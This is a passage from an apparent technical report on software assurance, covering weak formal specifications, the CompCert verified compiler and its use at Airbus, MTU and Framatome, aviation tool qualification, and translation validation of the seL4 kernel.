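Poor specifications are not unique to AI. Feng and colleagues found defects in about 10% of the reference specifications in two published benchmarks. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) worked with 794 real programs in Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking. They found five weak specifications in the part they analyzed by hand, about one for every 241 lines of code. Silva and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which the specification for IronFleet, a verified distributed system, did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. When other researchers switched off the code that removed duplicate requests,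 the system still passed its proofs.

### Checks that expose a bad specification

The IronFleet experiment is an example of *mutation*, in which someone changes the program but not the specification and runs the proof again. If the changed program still passes but gives a different output for some permitted input, the specification is weak.

Silva and colleagues automated this for Dafny. One of their programs calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given limit. Its contract required only that the answer not be negative. The tool replaced the whole program with one line that returns 0, and the proof succeeded. It then ran both versions on a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1. The original returned 462 and the replacement returned 0. Anyone can rerun the two programs to confirm that the contract is too weak.

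An AI model had written that contract when asked for a strong one. Of the 359 specifications labeled strong in comparable files, 252 (70.2%) were weak. In a sample of 404 weak specifications that mutating the program could expose, replacing the program with one that returns default values, such as 0 or an empty list, was enough to expose 73%. To show that a specification is strong, the tool instead tries to prove that any two outputs the specification allows for the same input are equal.

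Mutation finds places where the specification allows behavior it should rule out. It does not detect a strong specification of the wrong behavior, and it does not find functions that the specification omitted, which was the main problem in *SWE-Proof*. Some developers combine mutation with other checks. *P³* (2026) describes a process that adds an AI review to catch statements that are trivially true or unrelated to the function.

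Testing the specification on examples takes less work. For the sorting function, the specification should accept [1, 3, 3] as the output for [3, 1, 3] and reject [1, 1, 3]. Including wrong answers is essential. GPT-5.3 Codex appeared to get 77% of its specifications right when Agarwal and colleagues tested them with only valid inputs and correct outputs, but the figure fell to 58% when they added invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of these cases came from contestants who had written inputs to break each other's programs. The examples were also more reliable than an AI judge, which approved 49 of 191 specifications that the examples had shown to be wrong.

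Examples still miss some faulty contracts. Wang, Jiang and colleagues planted 943 changes in contracts known to match their references, and examples caught 81.8% of them. The examples missed all 72 changes that made a postcondition stricter. Such a contract may reject a correct alternative program, but it does not let a wrong one through. The examples also missed 76 of the 415 changes that made a postcondition looser, which is more worrying for an assessor.

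Another check is to state the requirement twice, in different forms, and prove that the two agree. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this for 3,037 programming problems. One version described the correct output, and the other was a test that a computer could run. Trying to prove that they agreed exposed errors in 31 problems that had already passed tests on examples and review by AI judges. People then reviewed 300 problems in full and found errors in 21. A later attempt to prove the programs correct revealed one more. In nine cases, both versions contained the same misunderstanding, so the proof that they agreed had succeeded despite the error. AI models had written both versions from the same description, so the two were not very independent.

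About 7% of those 300 problems still contained an error after the automatic checks, and people found almost all of the errors. *Intent Formalization* argues that only the user can ultimately judge whether a specification is right, since nobody else knows what the user meant. It describes a tool, TiCoder, that makes this judgment easier by showing the user inputs on which candidate programs disagree. For example, the user can reject [2, 2] as the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] without reading any logic. In a study of 15 professional developers, the share of correct judgments about AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with the tool. The study was small and used benchmark problems.

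### Whether a specification is easier to read than the code

Reviewing the specification instead of the program saves work only if the specification is easier to read. *The Specification Spectrum* objects that for messy real-world applications, a complete specification is often longer than the application and much harder to write. Reviewers would then have more to read than if they had reviewed the program itself.

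The few measured examples partly support this objection. Feng and colleagues show a function that decides whether a list was sorted and then rotated. Its specification takes 17 lines and the program 29, but each has about a dozen without the specification's comments and the program's annotations for the proof tool. Ma and colleagues give an example that computes the edges of a plot, and its specification is also nearly as long as the code. Hickey's far more favorable ratio, 25 lines of specification to 5,000 lines of code, is a proposed goal rather than a measurement.

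Supporters of proof can reply that a specification need not grow when the program does. The two conditions for sorting stay the same whether the program is ten simple lines or a heavily optimized routine. A single property can also cover a lot of code, as with the theorem that decompressing data compressed by the zlib library returns the original. *Trust the Spec, Not the Code* (2026) describes an online banking system whose code nobody read line by line. When scheduled payments were added to one-time payments, the generated code grew substantially, but the rule that transfers must conserve money did not change, and neither did its proof. However, that rule is only part of a banking specification, since it would permit a transfer to the wrong account. In the same project, once specifications grew past a few pages, the AI sometimes dropped whole sections without warning.

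Specifications save the most reading when the task is simple to state but the program is complicated because it has to be fast. They save much less when the program consists mainly of special cases, as payroll and tax software does, because the specification has to state each one and someone still has to check that none is missing.

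## Proving the compiler once

For a compiler, a specification saves a lot of reading. Compilers are complicated because their output has to be fast, but their main requirement fits in a sentence: the object code must do what the source program specifies. A *verified compiler* comes with a proof that it preserves the meaning of every program it accepts. Its developers write the proof once, and the proof covers every program anyone compiles with the compiler.

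The first proof of this kind appeared in 1967 and covered a compiler that could translate only arithmetic expressions. CompCert, the compiler that Airbus tried, extends the idea to almost all of C. Xavier Leroy of the French research institute Inria led its development. Its first public version came out in 2008, and the German company AbsInt has sold CompCert since 2015.

### What the theorem promises

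CompCert's theorem establishes *semantic preservation*, which means that compiled code behaves only in ways its source program allows. To prove this, the developers first had to define behavior. The CompCert manual defines *observable behavior* as everything about a running program that is visible to a user or detectable in the physical world, except its running time and memory use. This behavior consists of a trace, which lists the program's input and output operations in order, and a record of whether the program stops and, if so, whether normally or with an error. Addition and ordinary memory accesses do not appear in the trace, so the compiler may rearrange or remove them.

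The simplest theorem would be that the compiled program has exactly the same observable behaviors as the source. In *CompCert*, Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) give two reasons why this would be too strict. One is that C sometimes allows a program to behave in more than one way. Suppose a program computes f() + g(), where f prints "f" and g prints "g". C does not specify which call comes first, so "fg" and "gf" are both correct outputs. CompCert always calls g first, so the compiled program can print only "gf".

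The other reason is that C leaves the result of some mistakes undefined. Here is one:

```
int t[2];     // a table with two entries, t[0] and t[1]
t[2] = 1;     // writes past the end of the table
```

CompCert adds no check to stop this write. The 1 may land in unused memory, and then the program ends normally. It may instead overwrite the function's return address, so that the processor jumps to address 1 with unpredictable effects. Or the compiler may delete the write because nothing ever reads the table. The rules of C allow all three outcomes.

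The theorem makes room for both kinds of freedom. Let S be a source program and T the compiled program, and let B(S) and B(T) be the sets of their observable behaviors. If the compiler turns S into T without reporting an error, then

for every b in B(T), there is an a in B(S) such that a ⊑ b

The notation a ⊑ b means that behavior b improves on behavior a. This holds if the two behaviors are the same, or if a reaches an undefined operation and b matches a up to that point, whatever b does afterward.

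The theorem therefore gives no useful guarantee for the program with the bad write. It is useful only when someone has shown by other means that the source contains no undefined operations. It also covers only programs that CompCert accepts, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, much as the function that returned an empty list satisfied the first sorting contract. No proof is needed to rule that out, because users quickly find out whether a compiler accepts their code.

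When the source program is free of undefined operations, every behavior of the compiled program is one that the source allows. Suppose such a program reads a number v from 0 to 65,536 and prints the sum of the numbers below it, and a sound proof tool has shown that the source always prints v(v − 1)/2. The object code then always prints v(v − 1)/2 as well, whatever its instructions look like. DO-333 requires this property preservation.

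The theorem also rules out some additions that people look for when they trace object code. If a compiler inserted instructions that copied each input to a file, the copying would be an output operation with no counterpart in the source, and the theorem would be false. But the theorem would still hold if a compiler inserted instructions that only waste time, because time is not part of observable behavior. Engineers who use CompCert still have to calculate worst-case execution time from the finished executable.

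### How fifteen proofs make one

CompCert translates a C program into assembly code in 15 passes. Some passes rewrite the program in a language closer to the machine's, and others optimize it. The compiler uses eight intermediate languages, each with a formal semantics that defines exactly what every step of a program does. In assembly language, for example, a step executes one instruction and changes the contents of the registers or memory.

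For each pass, the developers proved a *simulation*. They first defined when a state of the program before the pass matches a state of the program after it. Then they proved two things:

1. The two programs start in matching states.
2. Whenever the states match and the original program takes a step, the new program can take some number of steps, possibly none, that perform the same input and output and lead to a matching state again.

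Take a simplified version of the pass that assigns variables to registers. The original program adds a and b and prints the result. The compiler has put a in register r3 and b in r4, and it reuses r3 for the result:

```
before the pass      after the pass

t = a + b            r3 = r3 + r4
print t              print r3
```

For this pass, two states match if every variable the program still needs has the same value as its register. If a is 7 and b is 5, then r3 contains 7 and r4 contains 5, so the first states match. After the addition, t is 12 and r3 contains 12. The sum has replaced the value of a in r3, but the program no longer needs a, so the states still match, and both programs print 12.

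Suppose a later line used `a` again. After the addition, `a` would still be 7 in the original program, but its register would contain 12. The states would not match, so nobody could complete the proof for a compiler that assigned registers this way. A test would expose the mistake only if it used a program with this pattern.

The real proof covers all programs and all values. It goes through each kind of statement and proves large cases from smaller ones. For example, to show that CompCert translates an expression a + b correctly, the developers assume that it translates a and b correctly and then reason only about the addition.

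The simulations prove the theorem only if two further conditions hold. First, the new program may take no steps while the original takes one, since an optimization may have deleted a useless instruction. If this could go on forever, an original program that kept running might match a new one that had stopped, so the proof has to show that it cannot. Second, a simulation shows that the compiled program can do what the source does, but the theorem also requires that it do nothing else. This follows because, once CompCert has fixed the order of evaluation, a compiled program has only one possible behavior for given inputs.

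The proofs for the individual passes are then easy to join. Each pass takes the previous pass's output as its input, and if one behavior improves on a second, which improves on a third, the first also improves on the third. Fifteen such proofs in a row connect the assembly code to the C program. Dividing the compiler into passes also makes it easier to extend, because a developer who adds an optimization has to prove only the new pass correct.

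The whole proof is about 100,000 lines long and took six person-years. CompCert's developers wrote it in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq, which helps people construct proofs and then checks them. By the manual's estimate, the argument would fill hundreds of pages on paper, and no mathematician would be willing to check it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had argued that people could never come to believe such unreadable proofs, but CompCert's developers rely on the proof assistant to check theirs.

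The proof covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms, including every optimization. It leaves out some early simplification of the source, assembling (turning assembly code into object code), and linking (joining the pieces into one executable).

CompCert optimizes only moderately. It keeps values in registers, avoids repeating calculations and removes useless ones, but it does not optimize loops, so it would keep the loop in the sum function that Clang replaced with a formula. Leroy and colleagues found that CompCert's code ran at least twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized code on two of three processor types. It was about 10% slower than GCC's code at the lowest optimization level and 20% slower than GCC's code at the highest.

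### What random testing found

Ordinary compilers have bugs. The CompCert manual quotes a 1995 report that twelve of twenty commercial compilers had defects in integer division. In a later study, all thirteen compilers tested sometimes produced wrong code for "volatile" variables, which programs often use to communicate with hardware.

The largest of the studies it quotes is *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011). They built Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and over two and a half years of using it they reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler errors. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for some.

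Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs, and found errors in earlier versions of CompCert. Those errors were in parts that the proof did not cover, and the developers corrected them. In the middle of the compiler, where the optimizations are, they found errors in every other compiler they tested but none in CompCert. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested for which Csmith could find no incorrect compiled code, after about six years of processor time.

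The tests on random programs are good evidence because they can reveal errors in the definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, which the proof alone cannot. A proof based on a wrong definition would still pass the checker, but the compiled programs would give wrong answers. Random programs would probably expose a gross error, but they are less likely to expose one that depends on an unusual feature of a particular processor.

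### The speed Airbus could regain

Airbus had given up speed to keep its fixed code patterns. In 2011, Bedin França and colleagues measured how much of that speed CompCert could recover. They compiled about 2,500 files from a prototype they had made as similar as possible to real flight control software. The table shows the changes relative to the usual compiler with optimization off. The cache is a small, fast memory close to the processor.

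| Compiler | Worst-case execution time | Code size | Cache reads | Cache writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | −12.0% | −25.7% | −76.4% | −65.1% |
| Usual compiler, optimized but without register allocation | −0.5% | +0.8% | +19.9% | +23.4% |
| Usual compiler, fully optimized | −18.4% | −38.2% | −81.8% | −76.6% |

CompCert saved about two-thirds as much time as the usual compiler did with full optimization. The middle row shows that most of the saving comes from register allocation, which keeps values in registers from one symbol to the next. Without it, the other optimizations saved almost no time.

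A year later, the team tried a newer version of CompCert on its larger case study of about 3,600 files, which *Formal verification of program obfuscations* (Blazy, 2015) lists as software for the A380 and the A400M. The average worst-case execution time of the program's tasks fell by 10.6%, and code size fell by 13.8%. Bedin França and colleagues considered this a significant gain for flight control software.

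The gain varied between sheets, the individual diagrams. The bound fell by 12.6% for sheets with average execution times, but by only 3.8% for the slowest. Many of the slowest sheets spend their time exchanging signals with hardware, which a compiler cannot speed up. In a few cases CompCert's code was slower, because it did more work on entering and leaving a function. The usual compiler also used better instructions for some operations, even with its optimizations off.

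These figures show that a verified compiler could save a useful amount of time on this kind of program. It was still unclear whether Airbus could certify the result, because the company's tests and timing analysis both depended on the fixed patterns.

### Carrying facts from the source into optimized code

CompCert's developers and the Airbus engineers replaced part of what the fixed patterns had provided with *annotations*. An annotation is a note that a programmer puts in the source code, and the compiler carries it through to the assembly code. For the table-lookup symbol, where the timing tool a³ needs to be told the range of i, the programmer writes the note next to the lookup in C:

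```
__builtin_annot("a3: entered with %1 = from 0 to 9", i);
```

CompCert replaces %1 with the place where it has put i, such as register r3, and prints the result as a comment at the corresponding point in the assembly code:

```
# annotation: a3: entered with r3 = from 0 to 9
```

The comment adds no instruction to the program, but CompCert's proof treats an annotation as an output operation that prints its text and the current value of i, so it belongs to the trace. The theorem guarantees that the compiled program has the same trace as the source, so the annotations must occur in the same order and with the same values in both. The developers got this guarantee with little extra work, by adding a new kind of event to a theorem they had already proved.

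In the 2012 trial, the comment appeared in the right place and named the right register in both copies of the lookup symbol, although optimization had made the copies quite different. A simple program could collect the comments and pass them to a³ without a new analysis each time the symbol library changed.

The proof guarantees where i is stored, but not that i lies between 0 and 9. The programmer asserts that range, and CompCert copies it into the assembly code whether or not it is true. If i could reach 12, the bound on execution time might be wrong even though the compiler had worked correctly.

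Annotations can also mark the start and end of each symbol and record its inputs and results. The theorem then guarantees that the compiled program enters and leaves the symbols in the same order as the source, with the same values. This matters to Airbus because its engineers test symbols one at a time. Without the annotations, the theorem covers only what the whole program sends to the outside world, so the compiler could merge two symbols or drop an intermediate result that somebody had tested. The engineers could use the annotations to argue that a test of one compiled version of a symbol holds for all its other compiled versions, but they were still discussing this argument in 2012.

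The marks limit how much the compiler can optimize, though, because it cannot remove or reorder them and must keep each recorded value available where the mark occurs. Code size fell by 25.7% in the 2011 trial but by only 13.8% in 2012, when the symbols carried marks. The program and the compiler version had also changed, so the marks may explain only part of the difference.

### Emergency generators at nuclear power stations

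MTU, a German engine maker, used a verified compiler in an industrial product. The company builds diesel engines that drive emergency generators at nuclear power stations, each supplying up to 7 megawatts of electrical power. If the grid fails, a station may depend on these generators to cool the reactor. A digital control unit keeps the engine at the required speed, or stationary when it must not run.

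MTU had previously used a commercial compiler with a long record of use and switched off its optimizations, for much the same reasons as Airbus. New errors in that compiler still came to light from time to time, and engineers had to evaluate each one and sometimes change their code and review checklists. Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) report in *CompCert* that after MTU changed to CompCert with its optimizations on, the highest possible processor load fell by about 28%, and the program needed about 40% less stack, the memory that functions use for temporary values. Better use of registers and memory explains most of the gain in speed.

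The figures compare optimized code with unoptimized code, so they show how much efficiency MTU had lost by cautiously leaving its code unoptimized. An ordinary optimizing compiler might have saved more, but it could not have given MTU a reason to trust the optimizations.

Switching to CompCert required little rewriting, and only one change to the C code was needed to fit the language CompCert accepts. But CompCert did not support the old compiler's way of marking functions that respond to interrupts, which are signals that make the processor stop its current work and deal with something urgent. The engineers had to write that part by hand in assembly language, which the compiler's proof does not cover.

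Since the proof does not cover every step from source file to executable, MTU divided the *tool qualification* into three parts:

| Step | Tool | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing, which inserts shared files and expands abbreviations | GCC | A test suite, with coding rules that keep the source within the features tested |
| Compiling C into assembly code | CompCert | The proof, with a test suite for the unproved part of reading the source |
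| Assembling and linking | GCC | A check of the finished executable by a tool called Valex |

MTU also used Astrée, an analysis tool that reports every possible undefined operation in a C program, along with some false alarms. If it reports none, the program meets the condition of the compiler's theorem.

AbsInt's Valex compares the assembly code that CompCert produced with the executable. For every C function that CompCert compiled and did not remove, Valex looks for the function in the executable, decodes its machine instructions and matches them against the assembly code. It also compares the sizes and starting values of variables, and checks that each name in the program always refers to the same address.

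Valex works by matching structure, as people do when they trace object code by hand. This is practical because assembling changes the structure very little. Most lines of assembly code become one instruction, and the rest become short sequences. The optimizations in the previous step are much harder to match this way, and MTU relied on the proof for those.

Kästner and colleagues include CompCert's developers and employees of MTU and AbsInt, so their assessment is not independent. They report that the new software passed all its functional tests but acknowledge that it uses a deliberately small and safe part of C. The tests therefore give little information about how CompCert handles more complicated programs. The division of the evidence is more useful to other assessors than the test results, because it gives each step a suitable check.

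### How readable CompCert's output remains

People could still trace CompCert's object code, so the experience at Airbus is weaker evidence than it may seem for accepting object code that nobody can trace. Bedin França and colleagues concluded in 2012 that the conventional analysis was "still feasible", since the optimizations removed calculations but left the branches mostly as they were. Airbus lost its fixed patterns, which require the exact instructions to repeat, but kept the broader match between source and object code that DO-178 calls for at Level A, where the main concern is unexpected branches and side effects.

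The theorem does not replace the other links between requirements and object code. If a programmer adds a function that nobody asked for, CompCert will translate it correctly. Somebody still has to trace the source code to the requirements, which is possible because the C program is readable.

More recent work at Framatome, which makes control systems for nuclear power stations, moves further from a line-by-line match. Its engineers draw diagrams of connected function blocks, a generator turns the diagrams into C, and CompCert compiles the C. The generated code often contains thousands of consecutive lines that each copy a few bytes. CompCert used to translate these lines separately, producing code about twice as large and slow as GCC's.

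*Certified Translation in TXS Core* (Kreckel and Bérard, 2026) describes a new optimization that merges copies between neighboring addresses into one block, then splits the block into pieces that suit the processor. For example, it could turn four one-byte copies into a single four-byte copy. On code for a reactor protection system, this made the affected sections 1.9 times smaller and faster on average, bringing them about level with GCC's output. The resulting instructions no longer correspond to individual lines of C, but Bérard proved the optimization correct in Rocq, as CompCert's developers had done for its other optimizations.

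A person could still understand a merged copy, so this is a modest step away from readable structure, but it shows how a proof makes such steps easier to accept. Every new optimization in a conventional compiler adds to the work of tracing, while CompCert's theorem stays the same when an optimization is added. A pass that replaced loops with formulas would need a harder proof, but no new argument about why the proof is enough.

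Framatome has kept structural checks where they are easy to make. A separate program checks that each diagram and the C code generated from it contain the same blocks and connections, and that the code calls each block before any block that needs its result. Kreckel and Bérard also hold that the final system still needs thorough validation even if the translation is proved correct. They value the proof mainly because engineers run their simulations and other analyses on the diagrams, and that work is of little use if the machine code behaves differently.

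### Getting credit for the proof in aviation

A proof does not automatically count toward an aircraft's approval. Developers have to qualify a tool before they can claim credit for its result. DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, explains how to do this, and EASA recognizes both DO-330 and DO-333.

AdaCore's *The DO-178C/ED-12C Standards Suite* describes the five tool qualification levels in DO-330. The lowest, TQL-5, is for tools that might fail to detect an error but cannot put one into the software, such as a program that measures test coverage. The highest, TQL-1, is for tools that could put an error into Level A software, such as a compiler. A tool is qualified only for one project and for a stated *certification credit*, meaning the objectives that the tool's result will help to satisfy.

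In 2011, under the older rules of DO-178B, Bedin França and colleagues saw two ways to use CompCert's proof. Airbus could qualify the compiler itself, which would require planning, documentation and verification as strict as for the flight control software. Research projects do not normally work that way, and nobody had qualified a compiler for such software before, so the team expected that winning the authorities' trust would take intensive effort. Alternatively, Airbus could use the proof in additional automatic analyses to show that each compilation had been correct, without qualifying the compiler as a whole.

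Qualification came about fifteen years later, for a different aircraft. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation (MFC_NG)* (2026) announced that CompCert had been qualified at the start of the year for a computer on the ATR 42 and ATR 72, two regional turboprops. The CompCert project's news page calls the qualification a huge effort by AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus. According to both, this was the first time developers of critical avionics software could claim credit under DO-178C, DO-333 and DO-330 for using a compiler.

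AbsInt names the objective as property preservation between source and object code, including when the compiler optimizes. In 2017, Moy saw no reasonable way to get this from a compiler. With the credit, developers can prove that the source code meets its low-level requirements and handles abnormal inputs properly, and use that proof in place of some of the tests on object code. Developers who have proved nothing about their source code cannot save tests this way, because the compiler has no proven property to preserve.

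AbsInt's announcement omits some details that an assessor would want. It describes the company's qualification kit as suitable for the highest assurance levels, but does not give the software level of the ATR computer or the qualification level of the compiler. It explains which kinds of test a proof can replace, but does not list the tests that the ATR project left out. It also does not mention objective A7-9, the Level A requirement to verify code that the compiler has added. *Building trust* (Blazy, 2026), a conference talk by one of CompCert's developers, describes the compiler as qualified for safety-critical avionics software, but also gives no level.

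The qualification is therefore firm evidence that a compiler's proof can replace some testing of object code on a real aircraft, but not yet evidence that an authority has accepted such a proof in place of tracing at Level A. The next project will have to qualify CompCert again for its own software and credits, although AdaCore notes that one success makes another much more likely.

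## Checking each translated program

An assessor who wants a faster compiler than CompCert, or cannot get a compiler qualified, can check the compiler's output instead. *Translation validation* means checking after each run that the output matches the input, without trusting the tool. Valex does this for the step from assembly code to executable, where the structure hardly changes. An optimizing compiler makes the check much harder, because its output can have a different structure from the source.

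*Translation Validation* (Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman, 1998) proposed checking each translation instead of proving the compiler correct in advance. Their compiler translated Signal, a language for systems that react to inputs, into C. Signal programs have a simple structure, and the compiler supplied evidence to help the validator. *Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied the method to GCC, comparing the program before and after each pass without help from the optimizer. According to *Translation Validation for Verified, Efficient and Timely Operating Systems* (Sewell, 2017), Necula wanted a quick way to make GCC more trustworthy, not a formal proof, and meant the failures to serve as bug reports. Most later projects followed Necula's approach. An assessor who wants to rely on the result needs the stricter version that Pnueli and colleagues intended.

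### Matching two programs by hand

The check for one function has four steps:

1. Translate the source and the object code into a common notation in which every operation has an exact meaning.
2. State which inputs and outputs correspond. On the ARM processor in the next example, the two arguments arrive in registers r0 and r1, and the result leaves in r0.
3. Find a relation between the states of the two programs that should hold at matching points, such as the start of each pass through a loop.
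4. Ask a solver for values with which the relation holds before a step but fails after it. If there are none, the step matches for every input.

Sewell, Myreen and Klein, in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), give an example without a loop. A C function averages two whole numbers, and GCC turns it into two instructions and a return:

```
source:        return (i + j) / 2;

object code:   add r0, r1, r0      r0 = r1 + r0
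               lsr r0, r0, #1      shift r0 right by one binary digit
```

The solver looks for values of i and j that give different results. No such values exist, because the order of an addition makes no difference, and dropping the last binary digit halves a number and rounds down, as C's division does here. The translation is therefore correct for all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs.

The source function is faulty. If i and j are both 4,294,967,295, the largest 32-bit number, their sum is too big for a register and wraps around, so the function returns 2,147,483,647. The object code returns the same wrong answer, and the validator accepts it. Translation validation shows that the object code behaves as the source does, so the source's mistakes carry over along with its correct behavior.

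A second example in the same paper shows a failed check. The C code adds eight numbers and divides the sum by 2, but the object code shifts the sum right by three bits, which divides it by 8. The paper describes the function as an average, so the 2 must be a misprint. Nobody caught it before publication, but a solver would have found it at once. When all eight inputs are 1, the printed C code returns 4 and the object code returns 1.

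Loops need the third step. GCC's version of the sum function adds two numbers on each pass. Leaving aside odd values of v, which need one extra addition, the two loops look like this:

```
source                       object code

while x < v:                 while y < v:
    result = result + x          r = r + 2y + 1
    x = x + 1                    y = y + 2
```

One pass on the right should match two passes on the left, so a natural relation is that r equals result and y equals x. All four variables start at 0, so the relation holds at first. Two passes on the left add x and then x + 1 to result, for a total of 2x + 1, and increase x by 2. One pass on the right does the same to r and y.

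The solver would still reject this proof. If x and y are 3 and v is 4, the source makes only one more pass and adds 3, while the object code adds 7. The real program never reaches that state, because x is always even when a pass begins on the right, but the relation does not include this fact. Adding "x is even" to the relation makes the proof succeed. A correct translation can therefore fail validation because the validator has not found a strong enough relation.

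Clang's version has no loop, so it has nothing to pair with the passes of the original loop. To validate it, a tool would have to derive that result equals x(x − 1)/2 at the start of every pass, a small mathematical fact that lining up the two programs would not reveal.

### Proving the validator

If the validator has an error, it may accept an incorrect translation. In 2008, Jean-Baptiste Tristan and Xavier Leroy addressed this problem by proving validators correct in Coq. Their validators checked instruction scheduling, in which a compiler reorders instructions so that the processor spends less time waiting. They proved that whenever the validator accepts a translation, the new code behaves as the old code did. The scheduler itself needs no proof and can use any method.

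Proving a validator correct can be much less work than proving the optimization correct, since checking a given order of instructions is simpler than finding a fast one. Validators can also be used inside a verified compiler. Some passes of CompCert have direct proofs, and others have an unproved optimizer followed by a proved validator. If the validator rejects the optimized code, the compiler can report an error or keep the code from before the optimization.

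### The seL4 kernel

The largest test of the strict approach is seL4, an operating system kernel whose developers had already proved its C code correct. That proof relied on the compiler being correct. Sewell and colleagues wanted to remove this assumption for an executable that unmodified GCC had produced from about 9,500 lines of C.

Their tool converts the C code and the executable into graphs of simple steps and compares them one function at a time. When a function calls another, the tool assumes that the called function gives equal outputs for equal inputs, and checks that function separately. The returned values and the final contents of memory must both match, so the check would fail if an added instruction secretly saved a copy of an input in memory.

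The table shows the results at two of GCC's optimization levels.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the executable | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions to compare | 260 | 225 |
| Proved to match | 234 | 145 |
| Proof failed | 0 | 18 |
| Abandoned without a result | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the proofs | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At level 1, the proofs covered every C function that the earlier verification had covered. Of the 26 abandoned functions, 21 operate the hardware directly, and the earlier proof had left them out too. Three more run only at startup and contain nested loops, which the tool could not handle. The last two belong to an optional shortcut for frequent operations and contain hardware operations. The proof still excluded the kernel's assembly routines, about 600 lines, and certain accesses to hardware registers.

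Level 2 is the kernel's normal setting, and level 1 made system calls 15–20% slower. GCC optimizes more across function boundaries at level 2, so hardware operations that the tool could not analyze ended up inside 47 other functions. Most of the 18 outright failures came from loops that GCC had unrolled or rearranged until the tool could no longer find matching points.

These failures matter for the choice between proof and legibility because the validator depends on some of the object code's structure, even though nobody has to read that code. Its functions must correspond to functions in the source, and its loops must run in step with the source's loops. Code that people don't have time to work through may be easy for a solver to check, but code that has been thoroughly reorganized can be too hard for both.

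Sewell's later tool handled much more. In 2017 it compared 258 pairs of functions at level 2, and only three comparisons failed. Sewell knew how to fix two of them, and the third exceeded a solver's time limit. The run took more than four days, including almost 19 hours on one function, though the fastest 90% of the functions took less than five hours in total.

The method also required changes to the kernel. In 2013, the team changed the types of some stored values so that GCC could lay them out in memory in only one way, and rewrote a function that had too many paths for the solvers to handle. By 2017, the source also contained 15 instructions that prevented GCC from making specialized copies of particular functions. When GCC optimized for small size, it made 96 such copies, and Sewell had no workaround.

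The 2013 work found no compiler bugs, which neither project was meant to find, but it did find places where GCC and the earlier proof relied on different interpretations of C. For example, C allows a compiler to assume that a program never uses one memory address for two incompatible types of data. A kernel sometimes has to break this rule when it reuses memory, and the earlier proof did not cover this. Sewell later found that the proof also lacked some conditions on calculations with memory addresses, and did substantial work to prove them. People who had spent years reading and verifying the C code missed these gaps until a tool had to connect the proof to real object code.

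Such gaps can lead to defects. seL4 reports no functional defects in the verified code since the 2009 proof, but it reports small defects in every class of unverified code, and it counts assumptions about the compiler as one of those classes.

### Keeping a binary proof up to date

In May 2021, *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021) announced that the proof now extended to the executable on RISC-V, an open processor design. This was the first such result for a 64-bit processor. Solvers have far more possible values to rule out with 64-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones, so a team around Matthew Brecknell and Zoltan Kocsis had to find ways to keep the problems manageable.

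However, a validation result applies to only one executable, and both the kernel and GCC have changed since. seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists nine combinations of processor and settings, only one of which, a 32-bit ARM board, has binary correctness. The 64-bit RISC-V entry includes proofs about the C code but not the binary proof. Spinale's *A Deep Dive into seL4's Binary Verification Story* (2025) described a rewrite of the comparison tool to support newer versions of the kernel and GCC, with level 2 and 64-bit ARM as further goals. The part that checks proofs was complete, but the part that searches for them was still in progress. According to Spinale's poster for the seL4 Summit (2026), the work continues with funding from the seL4 Foundation, though the *Development Roadmap* does not list it among the planned proofs.

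Heiser (2026) explains in *seL4* that with translation validation, users don't have to trust the compiler. This is true only where someone has carried out the validation, and general descriptions can hide whether a particular program has been checked. An assessor should ask for the result for the exact executable, with its compiler version and settings.

The tools can also help calculate a program's worst-case execution time, which requires knowing the maximum number of times each loop can run. Airbus relied on CompCert's annotations to carry these limits into the object code. Sewell's tool can do this without special support from the compiler, because it already matches loops in the object code to loops in the source. Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, report that the tools now run on the RISC-V kernel. Their analysis still lacks the actual limits,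 so for now it assumes that every loop runs ten times and gives only rough estimates.

### Why the seL4 team did not use CompCert

The seL4 developers first tried compiling the kernel with CompCert. Matt (2015), writing to the project's mailing list from the laboratory that developed the kernel, recalled that this required mostly cosmetic changes to the source. GCC's code ran significantly faster, but each release of CompCert narrowed the gap.

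The more basic objection was that two proofs about the same C program may be incompatible. *Compiling seL4 with CompCert* explains that CompCert's proof uses a different logic from the kernel's, and that nobody could be certain the two made the same assumptions about C. The kernel's proof might show that a program is correct under one reading of C, while CompCert preserved its meaning under another. This mismatch is more likely for operating system code, which deliberately breaks some of the C standard's rules.

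Translation validation avoids the problem by starting from the same formal description of the C program that the kernel's proof uses. If GCC's output matches that description, it doesn't matter whether GCC or the description follows the C standard. The comparison also covers linking, which CompCert's theorem does not cover.

CompCert has stronger evidence, though. Its theorem is a single statement checked by one proof assistant, while the seL4 result combines work in two proof assistants with a separate comparison tool that relies on solvers. In the 2013 version, one conversion between notations had no proof, and the tool's proof checker shared some code with its proof search. Framatome and Airbus had no large existing proof to connect to, so the seL4 team's main reason for rejecting CompCert would not have applied to them.

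### Code from random search and language models

Matt pointed out in the same message that a buggy compiler does no harm as long as it translates the program at hand correctly. Even a random number generator could serve as the compiler, if somebody could show that the binary it produced matched the source. The same holds for optimizations that a language model writes.

CryptOpt, which Joel Kuepper, Andres Erbsen and colleagues published in 2023, comes close to the random number generator. It produces the arithmetic routines at the core of cryptographic software, such as multiplication of very large numbers. Experts have often written these routines by hand in assembly language for speed. CryptOpt starts from a correct version, makes a random change, such as moving an instruction or choosing a different one, and times the result on the actual processor. It keeps the change if the code is no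 slower, and repeats this many thousands of times.

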